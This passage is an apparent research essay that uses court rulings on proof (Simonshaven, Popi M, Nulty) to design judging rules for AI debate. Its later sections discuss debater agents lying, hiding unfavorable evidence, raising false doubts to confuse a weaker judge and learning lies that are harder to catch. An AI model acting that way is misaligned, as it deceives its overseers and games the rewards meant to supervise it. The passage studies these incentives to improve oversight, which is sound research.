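Verheij (2019), in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities*, ranks complete descriptions of what might have happened, and the ranking can be numerical or not. The legal scholar Christian Dahlman used Bayes' rule directly, grouping pieces of evidence that depended on each other. Together with the other four, their analyses gave these results:

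| Analysis | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prakken | Arguments and counterarguments | Conviction not justified |
| Fenton and colleagues | Bayesian network | 74% probability of guilt, below their threshold |
| Dahlman | Bayes' rule with grouped evidence | Guilt not proved beyond reasonable doubt |
| van Koppen and Mackor | Comparison of stories | Story of guilt explains some facts more easily |
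| Bex | Stories tested by arguments | Story of guilt is best |
| Verheij | Ranking of complete cases | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt |

The analysts disagreed less than the table suggests. Bex and Verheij were mostly trying to reconstruct the appeal court's reasoning, which had led to a conviction, so their results are little guide to whether they would have convicted the husband themselves. Whatever the method, the conclusion depended much on how seriously the analyst took the other man.

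Each method relied on the analyst's judgment for its hardest question. Prakken had to decide which generalizations to accept, and Fenton and colleagues had to supply probabilities. Prakken and colleagues note that Dahlman might have found guilt proved if he had set the prior using a different method that he had helped develop. Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Reasonable Doubt in the Simonshaven Case*, objects that the argument-based and story-based analyses have no clear account of plausibility, and therefore none of reasonable doubt. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, considers a Bayesian analysis of a whole case unworkable, but agrees with Dahlman that Bayesian thinking guards against some errors, such as assuming that two hypotheses cover every possibility.

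Even people who study that error find it hard to avoid. Someone at the workshops suggested that the attacker might have been a criminal with a grudge against the husband. Prakken left this possibility out because he found it too implausible, and Fenton and colleagues left it out because the defense hadn't proposed it.

Nobody knows for certain who killed the woman, so the comparison can't show which method is most accurate. But it suggests that a judge of AI debate with a better method would still need good judgment about plausibility, which a judge who knows less than the debaters is likely to lack.

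### The ship and the submarine

English judges have considered whether a court may accept an account because its rivals have failed. The leading ruling is the House of Lords' *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (1985). The *Popi M*, an old ship in poor repair, sank in calm water off Algeria in 1978 after water entered through a hole in its side. To recover the insurance, the owners had to prove that a "peril of the sea" had caused the loss, and they blamed a collision with a submarine. The insurers blamed wear and tear, and offered an expert explanation of how it had made the hole.

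The trial judge, Bingham, effectively ruled out the insurers' explanation. He also had seven reasons to think the submarine explanation extremely improbable, but he accepted it because the only other possibility he saw was wear and tear of a kind that nobody could explain.

The House of Lords reversed the decision. Lord Brandon compared Bingham's approach to Sherlock Holmes's rule that once you eliminate the impossible, whatever remains must be true, and gave three reasons why a judge shouldn't follow it:

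- A judge doesn't have to choose an account. The judge can find that the party with the burden of proof hasn't met it.
- Elimination works only when all the relevant facts are known. This ship lay too deep for a diver to inspect the hole.
- It makes no sense to call an event extremely improbable and also find that it probably happened.

In the House of Lords ruling, Lord Brandon said Bingham had gone wrong by "regarding himself as compelled to choose between two theories." The burden of proof lay with the owners throughout. The insurers didn't have to prove any cause, so the failure of their theory didn't establish the owners' theory.

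A calculation with made-up numbers supports the ruling. Suppose a judge gives the submarine a probability of 6%, the insurers' explanation 2%, and all other causes 92%. Ruling out the insurers' explanation raises the submarine's probability to 6/98, or about 6.1%. It reaches 100% only if the judge leaves out the other causes. In the database case, the "none of these" option accounts for causes not on the list.

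### A fire with three suspects

"Improbable" can mean improbable before considering the evidence or improbable after considering it. Almost any specific cause of a rare event, such as a shipwreck, is improbable beforehand, so a judge who rejected every such cause could never explain the event.

The difference mattered in the Court of Appeal's *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013). A fire broke out at a recycling center where an electrician, Mr. Nulty, was working alone. The trial judge considered three causes: a cigarette end, sparks from a live cable, and arson by an intruder. He rejected arson and thought the cable was only a remote possibility. Mr. Nulty was an experienced electrician and former part-time firefighter, so he seemed unlikely to drop a cigarette in a building full of waste paper. But the judge held that the cigarette became "in law" the probable cause because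 the other causes were much less likely.

The Court of Appeal held that no such rule of law exists. Eliminating other causes may persuade a judge that the remaining one probably happened, but the judge must still ask whether all the evidence, including its gaps, supports that conclusion.

The court still upheld the result, because the two theories were improbable in different ways. The cable theory needed a rat to gnaw through hard insulation, someone to move the damaged part against metal, the power to start a fire when it came back on, and the cable to stay live for another half hour. Even if each step had a one in five chance given the steps before it, all four would have a 1 in 625 chance. The cigarette theory only required Nulty to act out of character. He had the opportunity, and there was some evidence against him. When the police mentioned a cigarette end and then asked for a DNA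 sample, he said he might have touched it while clearing rubbish.

The council's lawyer had proposed that judges list the possible causes, assign each a probability, and accept one that exceeds 50%. The Court of Appeal rejected this, partly on the ground that a past event either happened or didn't, so a judge can't properly give it a 25% chance. This objection isn't convincing, because a probability can describe what a person knows about a past event. If a coin has landed under someone's hand, a person who hasn't seen it can sensibly give heads a 50% chance. The court's requirement that judges consider gaps in the evidence is more convincing, because a list of causes treated as complete can hide those gaps.

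Judges still follow this approach when there are more than two possible causes. In *Christopher Stanley Smith v Turney William Logan & Anor* (2025), another fire case, the County Court at Manchester cited a ruling that a judge who is sure there are only three possible causes may accept the most probable one, "provided it was not improbable."

In the database case, this standard would narrowly allow a verdict against the migration agent, because the account blaming it had a probability of 54%. Once a fifth agent blamed the employee, that probability fell to 46%, and the right verdict would be that nobody had proved a cause. The standard also stops a judge with coherent probabilities from upholding several incompatible accounts, even if each gets its own debate.

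### Whether the best explanation is enough

Some legal scholars think fact-finders in court compare competing explanations of the evidence rather than work with probabilities. Allen and Pardo (2019) defend this theory in *Clarifying relative plausibility*. Under this theory, the claimant in a civil case wins if their explanation is more plausible than the defendant's.

One argument for relative plausibility is that judges who compare whole explanations seem to avoid a puzzle about claims with several parts. Suppose a claimant has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the damage. If each part has an independent probability of 70%, the claimant has proved both, yet the probability that both are true is only 49%. Wittlin argues in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism* that the puzzle affects relative plausibility too, and that the theory has no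 objective measure of how strong evidence is. But Wittlin doesn't think either problem seriously threatens the accuracy of verdicts.

Other critics question how much the theory adds. Gelbach (*It's all relative*, 2019) finds it an attractive description of how courts decide but sees no conflict between it and probability. Simon (*Thin empirics*, 2019) also tends to agree with the theory, but objects that Allen and Pardo make an empirical claim without testable hypotheses or data, and that the story model can't fill that gap.

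In *How plausible is the relative plausibility theory of proof?*, Ho (2019) doubts that proof is comparative. This is the most important dispute for a judge of many accounts. *The Popi M* is a hard case for a purely comparative rule. Under that rule, the owners should have won if their submarine explanation was more plausible than the only explanation the insurers had worked out. A defender of the rule can reply that the judge should also have considered a vaguer rival, some unknown defect in a worn-out ship. That seems right, but it makes the judge compare the leading account with everything else that might have happened.

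With 20 accounts, a rule that only compares them could uphold one that has only an 8% probability of being true. Tuzet (2019), in *Abduction, IBE and standards of proof*, defends relative plausibility provided that fact-finders also ask whether the best explanation meets the standard of proof. An AI judge would need that second step even more than a court does.

### What AI debate could borrow from courts

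Courts rarely have to pick one account from many. As van Koppen and Mackor point out, a criminal court decides whether this defendant committed the crime, not who did. Every other possibility counts as "not this defendant," so the two answers cover all the possibilities. A company could copy this by asking only what it needs to know, such as whether to keep using the migration agent. It would still have to weigh every other cause but wouldn't have to choose among them.

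A burden and a standard of proof would be easy to reproduce in AI debate, because they are only rules about when the judge may uphold an account. In court, the burden usually falls on the party who wants something changed. AI debaters don't differ in this way, so the obvious rule is that each agent has to prove its own account. The developer can set the standard according to how harmful a wrong verdict would be.

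Penalties for lying are harder to copy. Courts can imprison a witness for perjury, which is often far worse than anything the witness could gain by lying. A developer can lower an agent's reward, but only after catching the lie. Suppose a lie gains an agent 20 points when it works and the developer catches 5% of lies. The penalty would have to exceed 380 points for lying to lower the agent's average reward. If the developer also wrongly flagged 1% of honest statements, an agent would lose nearly four points on average for each honest statement. Large penalties therefore suit claims that the judge can check exactly, such as quotations from a log. Punishing only the lies that are caught may also teach agents to tell lies that are harder to catch.

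Duties to disclose evidence could work better in AI debate than in court. A court depends on the parties to hand over unfavorable documents. In AI debate, a developer can log every file an agent opens and every search it runs, and share the log with the other agents and the judge. If any agent had opened the badge record of the employee who knew the password, the judge would know. But an agent could still avoid looking for evidence that it expected to hurt its case.

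Independent experts pose the greatest difficulty. In the Milton Keynes case, each side called a fire expert and an electrical expert. The judge generally preferred the council's electrical expert, whose opinions rested on scientific reasoning, while the opposing expert often relied on assertion. A judge weaker than the debaters might not tell reasoning from assertion, especially after training had taught the debaters to sound scientific. An expert who worked for neither side would help, and in Otzipka and Volbert's experiment the court's own experts chose evidence that fell between the two sides' choices. But an AI expert that knew enough to correct the debaters would be as hard to supervise as they are, and if it came from the same model it might share their errors.

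Dutch judges have a duty to investigate for themselves, whereas English and American judges mostly rely on the parties. A judge of AI debate could ask for another test before deciding, such as running the script on a copy of the backup, and this would often be better than giving no verdict.

### What it costs to give no verdict

A court that finds nothing proved still settles the case, because the party with the burden of proof loses. But when a developer uses verdicts as training rewards, the agents may learn nothing from a debate that ends without a verdict.

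Giving no verdict in unclear debates can be worthwhile, even though it means rewarding fewer true accounts. Suppose the leading account has a 95% chance of being true in half of all debates and a 54% chance in the other half. A judge who always picked the leading account would reward a true account in about 75 of 100 debates and a false one in about 25. A judge who gave no verdict in the unclear half would reward about 48 true accounts and two or three false ones. With the second judge, the developer would need about 157 debates to reward 75 true accounts, but would reward only about four false ones instead of 25.

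This calculation assumes that the judge's probabilities are accurate. If the judge is confidently wrong about some kinds of account, withholding verdicts in unclear cases won't stop agents from exploiting that mistake.

The calculation also leaves out what the agents fail to learn. They would receive rewards only in clear cases, but supervision matters most in difficult ones. An agent with a true account that it couldn't prove would get no reward, just as the shipowners would have lost even if a submarine really had struck the *Popi M*. Over many debates, agents allowed to choose their own accounts could learn to favor ones that are easy to prove.

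The developer also has to decide what agents earn when there is no verdict. Suppose that in the database case the winner takes the whole reward if there is a verdict, and nobody earns anything if there isn't. An agent that expects to lose then has nothing to gain by confusing the judge, but the agents would still not mention the badge record.

If the four agents instead split the reward equally when there is no verdict, with a quarter each, the agent blaming the disks, which has almost no chance of winning, would gain by producing the badge record. But it would gain just as much by raising false doubts about the other accounts. A losing debater has the same reason to confuse the judge in a two-sided debate where the winner earns 1 point, the loser loses 1 and both get 0 without a verdict. A separate reward for evidence that the judge can check, whichever accounts it weakens, would cover the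 badge record but not false doubts.
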